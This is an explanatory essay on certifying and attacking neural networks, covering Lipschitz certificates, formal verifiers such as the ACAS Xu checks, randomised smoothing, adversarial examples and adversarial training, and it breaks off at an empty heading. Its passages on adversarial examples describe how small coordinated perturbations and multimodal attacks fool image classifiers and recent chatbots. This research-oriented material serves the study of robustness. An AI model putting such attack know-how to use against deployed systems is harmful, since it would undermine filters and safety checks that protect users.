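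If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance δ moves the logit vector by at most L·δ. The margin, which is the gap between the top two logits, shrinks most when the top logit falls and the next one rises by L·δ/√2 each. The margin then falls by √2·L·δ, so the label can't change while this amount is smaller than the original margin. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the label can't change within a radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, of the original input.

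A large margin doesn't show how far an input can move before the prediction changes unless the Lipschitz constant L is also known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. The ordinary network's margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network, which has L = 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

The formula contains neither the correct label nor the distance to the training data. A certificate therefore shows only that an answer is stable, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a filter for violent images passes one that it should block, with a margin of 0.5 and L = 1. The certificate proves that the filter will also pass every image within 0.35 of that one. An image of random static can be certified in the same way, even if it is far from the training data.

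To prove correctness, we need the certificate, a label and the separation assumption. Suppose the network labels a checked example correctly with certified radius R, and the classes are at least 2r apart. Any input from either class that is closer to the example than both R and 2r then shares the example's correct label, and the network gives it that label. If R is 0.35 and 2r is 0.2, the proof covers inputs from either class that are less than 0.2 from the example. This is the classification version of the inequality at the start of the section, and it also depends on an assumption about the target function that finitely many labels can't establish.

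Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, made the labelled examples part of the classifier. One version copies the label of the training example whose features, computed by a Lipschitz network, are nearest to the input's. If the distance between two inputs' features never exceeds the distance between the inputs, moving the input by δ changes its feature distance to each training example by at most δ. The label therefore cannot change while δ is less than half the difference between the feature distance to the nearest example with another label and the feature distance to the nearest example with the same label. On MNIST the average guaranteed radius was 0.86. Distances to the training data determine this radius, but the copied label can still be wrong.

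### What happens when layers multiply

The easiest way to find L for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers. If one layer can at most double a distance and the next can at most double it again, the two together can at most quadruple it. Twenty layers, each with a constant of 2, give 2²⁰, or about a million. With a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The smallest change to one pixel in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, so this certificate covers no other image the format can store.

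The product of the layer constants is often far larger than the network's true constant, because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Huster and colleagues give the example of |x| built as relu(x) + relu(−x). Its slope never exceeds 1 in size, but with distance measured by the largest coordinate change, the product is 2 because it counts both ReLUs as active at once, which never happens. Computing the exact constant would avoid this, but that is computationally hard for networks in general.

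Engineers can instead limit each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1, so that the product of the constants is also 1, regardless of the number of layers. ReLU already satisfies this limit. A linear layer stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, so dividing its weights by that value reduces its constant to 1. Another method restricts the weights to orthogonal matrices, which rotate and reflect their inputs without stretching them. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used an optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal throughout training, and scaled such networks to between 1 and 2 billion parameters.

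Limiting L gives a useful radius only if the margins are large, so training has to reward margins as well as correct labels. The shape of the network's function can also make the certificate inexact. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) proves that any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce can also be produced by a function for which this kind of certificate is exact. ReLU networks can't match that function exactly, because they consist of flat pieces, while the points at a fixed distance from a corner form a curved surface. Where ten flat boundaries meet at right angles, a simple certificate can reject a whole small cube of inputs facing the corner, although only about 0.25% of the cube is too close to the corner. Extra units can approximate the curve, but they make the network larger.

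The bound also assumes that the software implements the proof correctly. Software often estimates the largest singular value with a method that approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite work by Tobler and colleagues on flaws of this general kind in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

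### The difficulty with attention

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, rely on attention layers, which replace each token's representation with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on products of the representations, so a large value at one token can magnify a small change at another. For example, suppose three tokens are represented by the numbers 0, M and −M, in a layer whose learned weights all equal 1. The first token's products with all three are zero, so it averages them equally and gets 0. Raising that token slightly raises its output by about (2M² + 1)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 when M is 10 and 6,667 when M is 100, and it grows without limit as M increases. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant under any of the usual distances.

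Attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a bounded region, but according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), known bounds on it grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Engineers can also redesign the layer. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained modified transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. With a constant below 10, the model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the upper bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, and a certificate that involves dividing by that number would be useless. The model's internal values stayed small on real text, so its typical sensitivity was probably far lower than the bound, but that doesn't prove anything about the worst case.

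Text also needs its own measure of distance. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for language classifiers in which distance is the number of edits to the input. One edit can insert the word "not", which may reverse the correct answer, so a small edit distance is no evidence that two texts should get the same label.

### K-DAREK

Certificates deal only with the network's side of the inequality. K-DAREK bounds the gap between the network and the wanted function for numerical outputs, but it doesn't directly apply to yes/no outputs, for the reason given above. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh first posted K-DAREK in October 2025 and describe it in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*.

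The network's first stage passes each input coordinate through its own small ReLU network with a limited Lipschitz constant, then adds the results to form a list of features. The second stage passes each feature through a spline, a curve made of cubic pieces joined at points called knots, and adds the results. The knots come from selected training examples, where the network's error is known.

The bound follows the two stages:

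error at x ≤ spline error + L_spline × L_first × (sum of coordinate distances to the nearest knots).

The spline error combines the known errors at nearby knots with a limit on how far the target function could bend between them. The second term of the bound is a constant multiplied by a distance. If the target function has one input and a constant of 10, each stage gets a constant of √10, and a point 0.1 from the nearest knot adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the bound. The user must therefore supply two limits on the target function, one on its slope and one on how quickly its third derivative changes. The guarantee holds only if these limits are valid, but Ataei and colleagues estimated the constants from the training data in their experiments.

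A weakness of the distance term is that it looks for the nearest knot separately in each coordinate. With knots at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the point (0, 1) matches a knot in each coordinate, so its distance term is zero, even though it is one unit from both knots. Only the spline error can reflect how unfamiliar the combination is. Ataei and colleagues don't prove that the total bound always grows with distance, but they tested this on a task of locating faces in photographs. Moving away from the nearest knot raised the two-stage model's bound or left it unchanged at 73% of test points with two input coordinates and at 95% with 100.

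They also measured the violation rate, the share of test points where the true value fell outside the bound. If all the assumptions held, it would be zero. On the function 10·cos(x), with 50 training points and nine knots, the rate averaged 0.27%, and it fell to zero when they placed extra knots beyond the ends of the range. Their earlier design, built entirely from splines, had rates of 8.48% and 1.38% in the same two tests. On six real datasets, including concrete strength and wine quality, the two-stage version had a rate of zero on five and 0.75% on the sixth. A version with one more layer had no violations on any of the six.

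These low violation rates came with very wide bounds. In the cosine test with no violations, the network's typical error was about 0.24, but the average bound was 10.1. Always predicting zero would give an error of at most 10. Using 15 knots instead of nine lowered the average bound to 2.6, with a violation rate of 0.07%. Removing the limit on the first stage's layers raised the average bound to about 2,379.

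A wide bound can still be informative where data are missing. In another test, Ataei and colleagues hid a smooth bump of height 10 in a region with no training data, and tried five different functions around it. As expected, the network never recovered the bump, but its bound widened enough to contain the true function every time. The bound held because the bump was gentle. A much narrower bump of the same height would have been steeper, and training data from outside the region could not have shown that the estimated constant was too low for it.

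Ataei and colleagues repeated the cosine test with noisy outputs and deliberately lowered the constant to see what a wrong value does. At the full value, 1.5% of test points fell outside the bound, which they attribute to the noise. At half the value, 6.6% did, and at a tenth, 44.5%. The average bound shrank from 8.98 to 0.52, so it looked more precise as it became less reliable. The network's typical error stayed at about 0.58 throughout, so checking its accuracy would not have exposed the mistake.

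## How much of the input space can certificates cover?

A bound that grows with distance is useful only near a labelled example, so covering every input requires a labelled example near each one. Suppose every input coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and each labelled example settles the answer for all inputs within 0.1 of it in every coordinate. Each example then covers a box 0.2 wide, and five such boxes fit along each side of the space. With d coordinates, full coverage requires 5^d examples, which is 25 for two coordinates, 9,765,625 for ten, and about 10⁵⁴⁸ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

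Existing collections cover almost none of the input space. If we draw a box around each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, extending 8/255 either way in every colour value, the boxes together fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ of the space.

### A surface inside the space

Nearly all of that space consists of images that look like static, so the usual reply to the counting argument is that real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. For instance, photographs of one cup on a turntable form a curve because only the angle changes, and a few dozen labelled photographs might cover that curve however many pixels each has. In 2021 Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, vary in only 26 to 43 dimensions, although each consists of 150,528 numbers at the usual size.

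Putting 26 and 43 into the same formula gives about 10¹⁸ and 10³⁰ labelled examples, far fewer than before. The conversion is crude, since a real surface is curved and its size is unknown, but even 10¹⁸ is far more examples than anyone could label.

The reply works better when someone can describe the surface explicitly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built on a network that draws camera images of a vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The two were joined into a single network, and the competing programs had to check whether the estimated distance stayed close to the requested one throughout small ranges of the five inputs. The best programs settled 20 of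 the 21 checks, proving eight and finding violations in 12. However, each proof covers only images that the first network can draw, and a real camera may produce others.

Attackers who can set pixel values have no reason to stay on the surface. At any point on a 43-dimensional surface in ImageNet's pixel space, they can move off it in more than 150,000 independent directions. Inputs from new situations can also fall off the surface, because researchers estimate it from data they have already collected. For example, tissue slides with unfamiliar staining, like those from the fourth hospital in the tumour experiment, may not lie on a surface estimated from other hospitals' slides.

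### What the best certificates allow

In practice, researchers certify small neighbourhoods around test images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably gives the same label everywhere within a stated radius. Hu and colleagues reported the leading results for Euclidean radii in January 2026, using the margin formula from the previous section. The other rows below are for networks that Konstantin Kaulen contributed to the competition, and their radii limit the change in each colour value separately.

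| Collection | Allowed change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 in every colour value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every colour value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
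| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 in every colour value | 41.9% | 28.4% |

These changes are very small. An ordinary image file records colour values in steps of 1/255, so a Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 steps if all the others stay the same. If the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, the same radius allows only 0.65 of a step in each, which is less than the file can record. A radius of 108/255 allows about two steps in each. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a Euclidean change of √3, or about 1.73, so none of the Euclidean certificates in the table covers it. A change of 8/255 in every value is about 3% of the range from dark to bright, and would show at most as faint grain.

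The classes are far enough apart to allow much larger radii. Huster and colleagues measured a gap of 4.58 for most CIFAR-10 images, more than ten times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

Larger networks and more training data have raised certified accuracy. On ImageNet at radius 1, Hu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter network reached 22.4% certified accuracy, up from 14.2% for an earlier design. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network without adding data improved ordinary accuracy but reduced certified accuracy at the larger radii, so Hu and colleagues added artificially generated training images. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, but they doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

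### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Formal verification does not have to use distance from examples. A verifier takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition that defines a bad output, then searches for a permitted input that produces one. It may find such an input, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A proof rules out bad outputs for every input in the set, including those nobody has tested.

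Suppose a network computes relu(x) + relu(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the rule to prove is that its output never exceeds 1.5. A relaxed method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the sum is between 0 and 2, which is true but too loose to prove the rule. If the verifier splits the inputs at zero, one ReLU is always off in each half, so the sum is at most 1 and the rule is proved. But every split adds cases, and a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of "on" and "off".

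No known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Brau and colleagues cite the proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification, which must always reach the right answer, is NP-complete for ReLU networks. We can see why by turning a logic puzzle, of a kind long known to be NP-complete, into a network. Suppose the puzzle requires "a or b or not c", where each letter is true (1) or false (0). The unit relu(c − a − b) gives 1 if the requirement fails and 0 if it holds. For a between 0 and 1, the expression relu(a) − relu(2a − 1) is zero only when a is 0 or 1, so it can exclude values in between. A network can combine one unit for each requirement with two for each letter. Any input that makes all these terms zero solves the puzzle, so a fast verifier for every ReLU network could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

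Particular networks can be much easier to check than the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 logic puzzles encoded in a similar way, with up to 100 variables, and four programs each solved all of them. Across the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 checks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Both combine relaxed bounds with splitting. A deliberately simple program that used relaxed bounds without splitting produced 544 proofs.

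The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties, although some allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers were harder, and the winner proved 123 of 200 checks on two image transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, for changes of at most 1/255 per colour value. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the organisers counted ten of its answers on other tests as incorrect, and the transformer test omits most cases that could expose a false proof. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, returned at least one answer that counted as incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

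Limited computing time may also lower the certified accuracies in the table. For the CIFAR-10 network with 66.0% certified accuracy at 2/255, the verifier produced no result for another 6.6% of test images within 1,000 seconds each. The share that is both correct and stable could therefore be as high as 72.6%.

### Aircraft that must not collide

The best-known success of this method involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and does not depend on training points. Researchers have built 45 small neural networks to issue the system's turn advisories. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, so a rule can be written as an inequality between scores that must hold over a whole region of encounters. Under one rule, "clear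 of conflict" must not have the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

The standard test has ten rules. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. When researchers first ran these checks, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Ladner and colleagues report that the rule held in 139 checks and failed in 47. For each failure, the program supplied an encounter in which the network broke the rule.

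The low dimension helps a great deal, because five coordinates need only 3,125 boxes in the covering calculation. Labels at the centres of those boxes could still miss a narrow bump between them, whereas the verifier's proof covers every input in the region. The proof does not show that an advisory is the best one, or even a good one, where none of the ten rules applies.

Another test in the competition covered every state within stated limits, instead of selected regions, for several simulated control tasks with two to six state variables. A network was supposed to identify states from which the controller could stay safe indefinitely. The best programs proved this kind of safety property in six cases and disproved it in six.

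### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks that are too large for a verifier, at the cost of certifying a different classifier. The method adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the original network gives the most common label and the next most common, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the certified Euclidean radius is

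radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. A small move of the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the probabilities can't change abruptly. Brau and colleagues show that this amounts to a Lipschitz limit of 1/σ on Φ⁻¹(p), whatever the original network does.

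The certificate is probabilistic because it relies on estimates of p₁ and p₂ from a finite number of votes. If all 1,000 noisy copies of an input get the same label, p₁ is at least 0.9931 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23 with σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous votes the radius rises to 1.91, so running the network 100 times as often increases it by just over half. The 0.1% risk of an invalid certificate comes from the random noise. If the bound on p₁ holds, the guarantee covers every input within the radius, including any chosen by an attacker.

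More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise's standard deviation is half the range from black to white, so the original network has to recognise a heavily obscured image.

### Sampling instead of covering

Smoothing certifies one input at a time, whereas *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee over a whole distribution. The method samples images from that distribution and records the network's confidence on each one and the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. If no sampled image with confidence of at least κ has such an input closer than ρ, the theorem limits how often an image with that confidence will have one.

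The main setting uses a random sample of 989,534 images. With probability at least 99% over the choice of sample, fewer than 1% of images with confidence κ or higher have a label change closer than ρ. This holds for every such pair of κ and ρ at once, provided that κ is low enough for the sample to show that at least 1% of images reach it. With looser settings, a sample of 31,635 images is enough to limit the share of these images with a label change closer than ρ to 5%.

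The sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network. Each image is plotted as a point on a plane by its confidence and distance, and the counterexamples for any κ and ρ are the points in one rectangular corner of that plane. The sample only has to be large enough to include a point from every corner that has more than a small probability. The method avoids the 5^d calculation by giving up the claim about all inputs, so unsafe inputs may remain as long as they are rare under the distribution.

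The guarantees also depend on how the distance to the nearest label change is measured. For their CIFAR-10 networks, one of which has 9.5 million parameters, Blohm and colleagues searched for label changes with an attack program, which can miss the nearest one. These guarantees therefore cover only label changes that the attack would find. On MNIST they also used a formal verifier, which gives a true lower bound on the distance.

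Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantees on unseen images in 230 runs with 40 networks, and the guarantees appeared to hold in 211. In the other 19, the estimated share of failures exceeded the 1% limit, reaching at most 1.7%. They suggest this was partly because they had made the large samples by adding noise to a limited set of real images.

A version of the theorem covers this problem, in which the sample comes from a slightly different distribution. If Λ is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions, the 1% limit becomes (0.0001 + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ). When Λ is 0.001, the limit is about 12%. When Λ is 0.005, or half a percentage point, the limit exceeds 100% and the certificate guarantees nothing.

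### Writing "harmful" as a formula

A verifier can only prove what someone has written as a condition on outputs. Engineers can write such conditions for ACAS Xu because its outputs are five scores, and for a power grid because voltages have known limits. In one competition test based on voltage limits, the winner settled 68 of 69 checks. For image classifiers, researchers usually require the network to give every image near a test image the test image's correct label, which assumes that the label is correct for all of them.

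There is no comparable condition for a chatbot. A developer could forbid a particular string of words, but the same instructions may be harmful in one conversation and harmless in another, and a harmful answer can take countless forms. The rule could instead require that a second network classify every answer as harmless. The proof would then show only that the answers receive that classification, which may be wrong for some of them.

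Existing certificates for language cover much less than a chatbot's behaviour. The competition's safeNLP test uses small classifiers that could serve as filters. One of its datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and another contains medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the test reduces to 30. The researchers alter a sentence's characters or words, or have another language model paraphrase it, and find the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The verifier checks whether a classifier with 128 hidden units gives the right label throughout the box.

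The two best programs settled all 1,080 of these checks, proving 418 and finding violations in 662. Each proof covers only the small classifier inside one box, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase can fall outside the box. Violations are hard to interpret because the point where one occurs may not correspond to any sentence.

The edit-counting certificates from the previous section also apply only to classifiers, not to models that write replies. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. In 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen began work on ZonoGPT, a method for verifying large GPT models. But even if a verifier could handle a full-sized language model, someone would still have to specify which replies count as harmful for every permitted conversation.

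## Is an input close to the training data safe?

Certificates protect small neighbourhoods around some inputs. Elsewhere, closeness to a correctly labelled example gives little protection against someone searching for an error. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues altered malicious PDF files until a trained detector accepted them, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that alterations too small for people to notice changed the answers of image networks. Szegedy's group named such inputs adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong.

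Altered images can still fool current models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such an attack works. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested attacks that combine images and text on 15 recent models, and even one of the less effective attacks had success rates of 30% to 50%. But many attacks of that kind change the input a lot, so these rates measure general vulnerability rather than instability close to familiar inputs.

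### Many small changes in the same direction

A linear classifier shows how a tiny change can have a large effect. It multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and no colour value may change by more than 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value by that much moves the score by only 0.0003. But if every value with a positive weight rises and every value with a negative weight falls, all the effects have the same sign, and the score rises by

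3,072 × 0.031 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about √3,072 × 0.031 × 0.01 ≈ 0.017. The coordinated change shifts the score 55 times as much as the random one, although both move every value by the same amount. For an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values, it shifts the score 388 times as much. Testing a network with random noise can therefore make it look much more stable than it is.

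Deep networks aren't linear overall, but ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so a similar calculation works close to an input. Zack Davis's post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) points out that networks are easy to attack for the same reason they are trainable. Engineers can calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in any weight, and an attacker can do the same for any pixel.

This arithmetic explains how small changes add up. It doesn't explain why training produces a network that is so sensitive to changes people ignore.

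### Two spheres, one inside the other

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied that question on data they fully understood. Each input was a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to identify which sphere the point was on. A point's distance from the centre is enough to classify it correctly every time.

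One of their networks computes a weighted sum of squares,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the point's coordinates along 500 perpendicular axes and the α's come from training. It answers "inner" if the sum is below 1 and "outer" if it is above 1. For this network to be right everywhere, every α must lie between 1/1.3², which is about 0.59, and 1.

After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million random points from each sphere. But 325 of its 500 α's were outside the permitted range (a figure caption gives 394), so it had to misclassify some points on the spheres. These points have a length of exactly 1 or 1.3, like all the others, so they belong to the training distribution and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag them.

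An example in which every α is wrong shows how so many wrong α's can produce so few errors. Let half the α's be 0.5 and the other half 1.1. A random point spreads its length almost evenly over the 500 axes, so its sum is close to the average α, 0.8, multiplied by the squared radius. That gives 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network classifies both correctly. It would misclassify fewer than one random point in 10¹⁸. But an inner point exactly on an axis with an α of 1.1 has a sum of 1.1, so the network classifies it as outer. An outer point on an axis with an α of 0.5 has a sum of 0.845, so the network classifies it as inner.

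Gilmer and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network on 50 million points, and it too made no errors on 20 million random ones. When they searched only on the inner sphere, they still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Distance from the training data would therefore be a misleading warning sign here, because a misclassified point 0.18 from a training example is much closer to the data than a fresh random point, which the network almost certainly classifies correctly.

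In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started the weighted-sum network with all its α's correct and continued training. The average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors again. Because the loss is an average, training had improved the scores of typical points at the expense of rare ones. The errors weren't inevitable, since the same kind of network ended up with all its α's in the permitted range when it received fresh points throughout training instead of a fixed million.

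### How far geometry forces the errors

Gilmer and colleagues proved that on the spheres even a tiny error rate puts errors close to almost everything. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from randomised smoothing. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10. With an error rate of one in a million it is 0.21, so cutting the errors by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance.

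Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever direction we choose as north. To put a classifier's errors as far as possible from all other points, we would pack them into a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds even 1% of the surface extends nearly to the equator, where most points are. This limit on distance applies to any classifier, however it was built. In 60 training runs with three network designs, the measured distances came close to the limit, so the errors were nearly as far away as the networks' error rates allowed.

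The theorem doesn't constrain a classifier with zero error, and a perfect classifier for the spheres is easy to write down. A nearly perfect one can also be learned from the distances between points. Two random points on the same high-dimensional sphere are almost always about √2 times the radius apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one, while points on different spheres are about 1.64 apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses these differences by linking every pair of points closer than a threshold just above 1.41. The inner points then form one dense cluster, while the outer points have no links. Moving a point slightly doesn't change this pattern, so after training on a modest amount of data, the classifier makes almost no errors, even under attack.

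Real images are also less evenly spread than points on a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to an error was only 1.3. The network's error rate alone didn't force the errors to be that close, so geometry is at best part of the explanation for real images.

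### Patterns that work until someone alters them

An adversarial example built for one network often causes errors in others too, and they may even give the same wrong answer. This would be unlikely if the errors were independent accidents of training. As Davis recounts, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that predict the correct label in ordinary photographs but that a tiny alteration can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, and ordinary training doesn't favour the patterns people use over them.

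In one experiment, researchers slightly altered photographs until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. A person would consider every example mislabelled. A new network trained only on these examples still performed well on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

One objection was that the alterations might have added faint traces of patterns that people do use. In the exchange around *Robust Feature Leakage*, Ilyas and colleagues answered with a version of the dataset in which all images of one class receive the same wrong label. If every dog is labelled "cat", the dog's shape is still in the picture, so a network that learned from shapes would call ordinary dogs "cats". Networks trained on this version still generalised to the correct labels, so the fragile patterns were enough by themselves to produce that generalisation.

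I find this the most convincing account of why attacks transfer between networks, but it doesn't cover every case.

Researchers can also construct adversarial examples that fool one network but no other network trained for the same task, and shared patterns can't explain these examples.

### Perfect scores and an unstable network

A third explanation is that training rewards correct answers on the examples but ignores the inputs near them. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network can classify every training and validation example correctly and still be unstable on nearly half of them, even if the classes are well separated.

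Suppose a network outputs "yes" inside a cube and on its surface, and "no" outside it, and many of the "yes" examples sit exactly on the cube's corners. The network gets all of these examples right, but a small random step from a corner stays inside the cube only if every coordinate moves inwards, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ in n dimensions. In ten dimensions, 1,023 out of 1,024 such steps change the output. With 10,000 examples, the theorem makes it practically certain that at least 4,500 of them are unstable in this way.

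A slightly larger cube would give the same answers on every example and would also be stable. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, in their setting, there is always a stable network of the same architecture that makes no errors. Both networks have a loss of zero, so minimising the loss doesn't favour the stable one. Limiting the slope before the final yes/no step doesn't help either, because training can meet the limit by shrinking the slope and the margins by the same factor, which leaves every answer unchanged.

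The theorem concerns specially constructed distributions, and doesn't show that training on photographs produces accurate but unstable networks. It does show that perfect scores don't guarantee stability. The theorem's stable network is also consistent with Yang and colleagues' result for separated classes, so a network can be accurate in that setting without making errors close to familiar inputs.

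These explanations are compatible. Much of what networks learn may be fragile patterns, training on an average loss does little to remove the last rare errors, and in high dimensions a few rare errors can be close to almost every input.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training, which averages the largest loss near each example, has this objective:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

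Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training input with label y, L is the loss, and S is the set of permitted changes δ, such as all changes of at most 8/255 to each colour value. Throughout training, a program searches for a damaging change to each training image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

The gains are large, since an ordinary network gets almost nothing right under the attacks in the table below. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category, all from 2024 or earlier. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

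| Collection | Allowed change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 in every colour value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in every colour value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

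Later results are similar. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), reached 75.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and a better 95.8% on unaltered images. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 68.9% accuracy for a vision-language model on pet photographs with changes of up to 4/255.

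Making a model robust lowers its ordinary accuracy. Some of the gap between the third and last columns comes from differences in design, but Bunzel found that the adversarially trained ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinarily trained models of the same or the closest standard design.

Davis quotes a 2018 disagreement between two AI safety researchers about whether more computing power could make networks robust to adversarial inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that functions learned by gradient descent would always have "weird squiggles" that a powerful search could find, and that no realistic amount of computing would remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work given a large enough network and enough data. Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano's view.

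In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of many sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a curve to the results. Robust accuracy kept rising with scale, and a larger run planned using the curve reached 73.7%. But the curve levels off near 90%, and matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips at the time. This estimate is a long extrapolation, and a better training method could change it. It is less clear whether scale helps language models, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites findings that larger ones aren't consistently more robust.

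### What a failed attack proves

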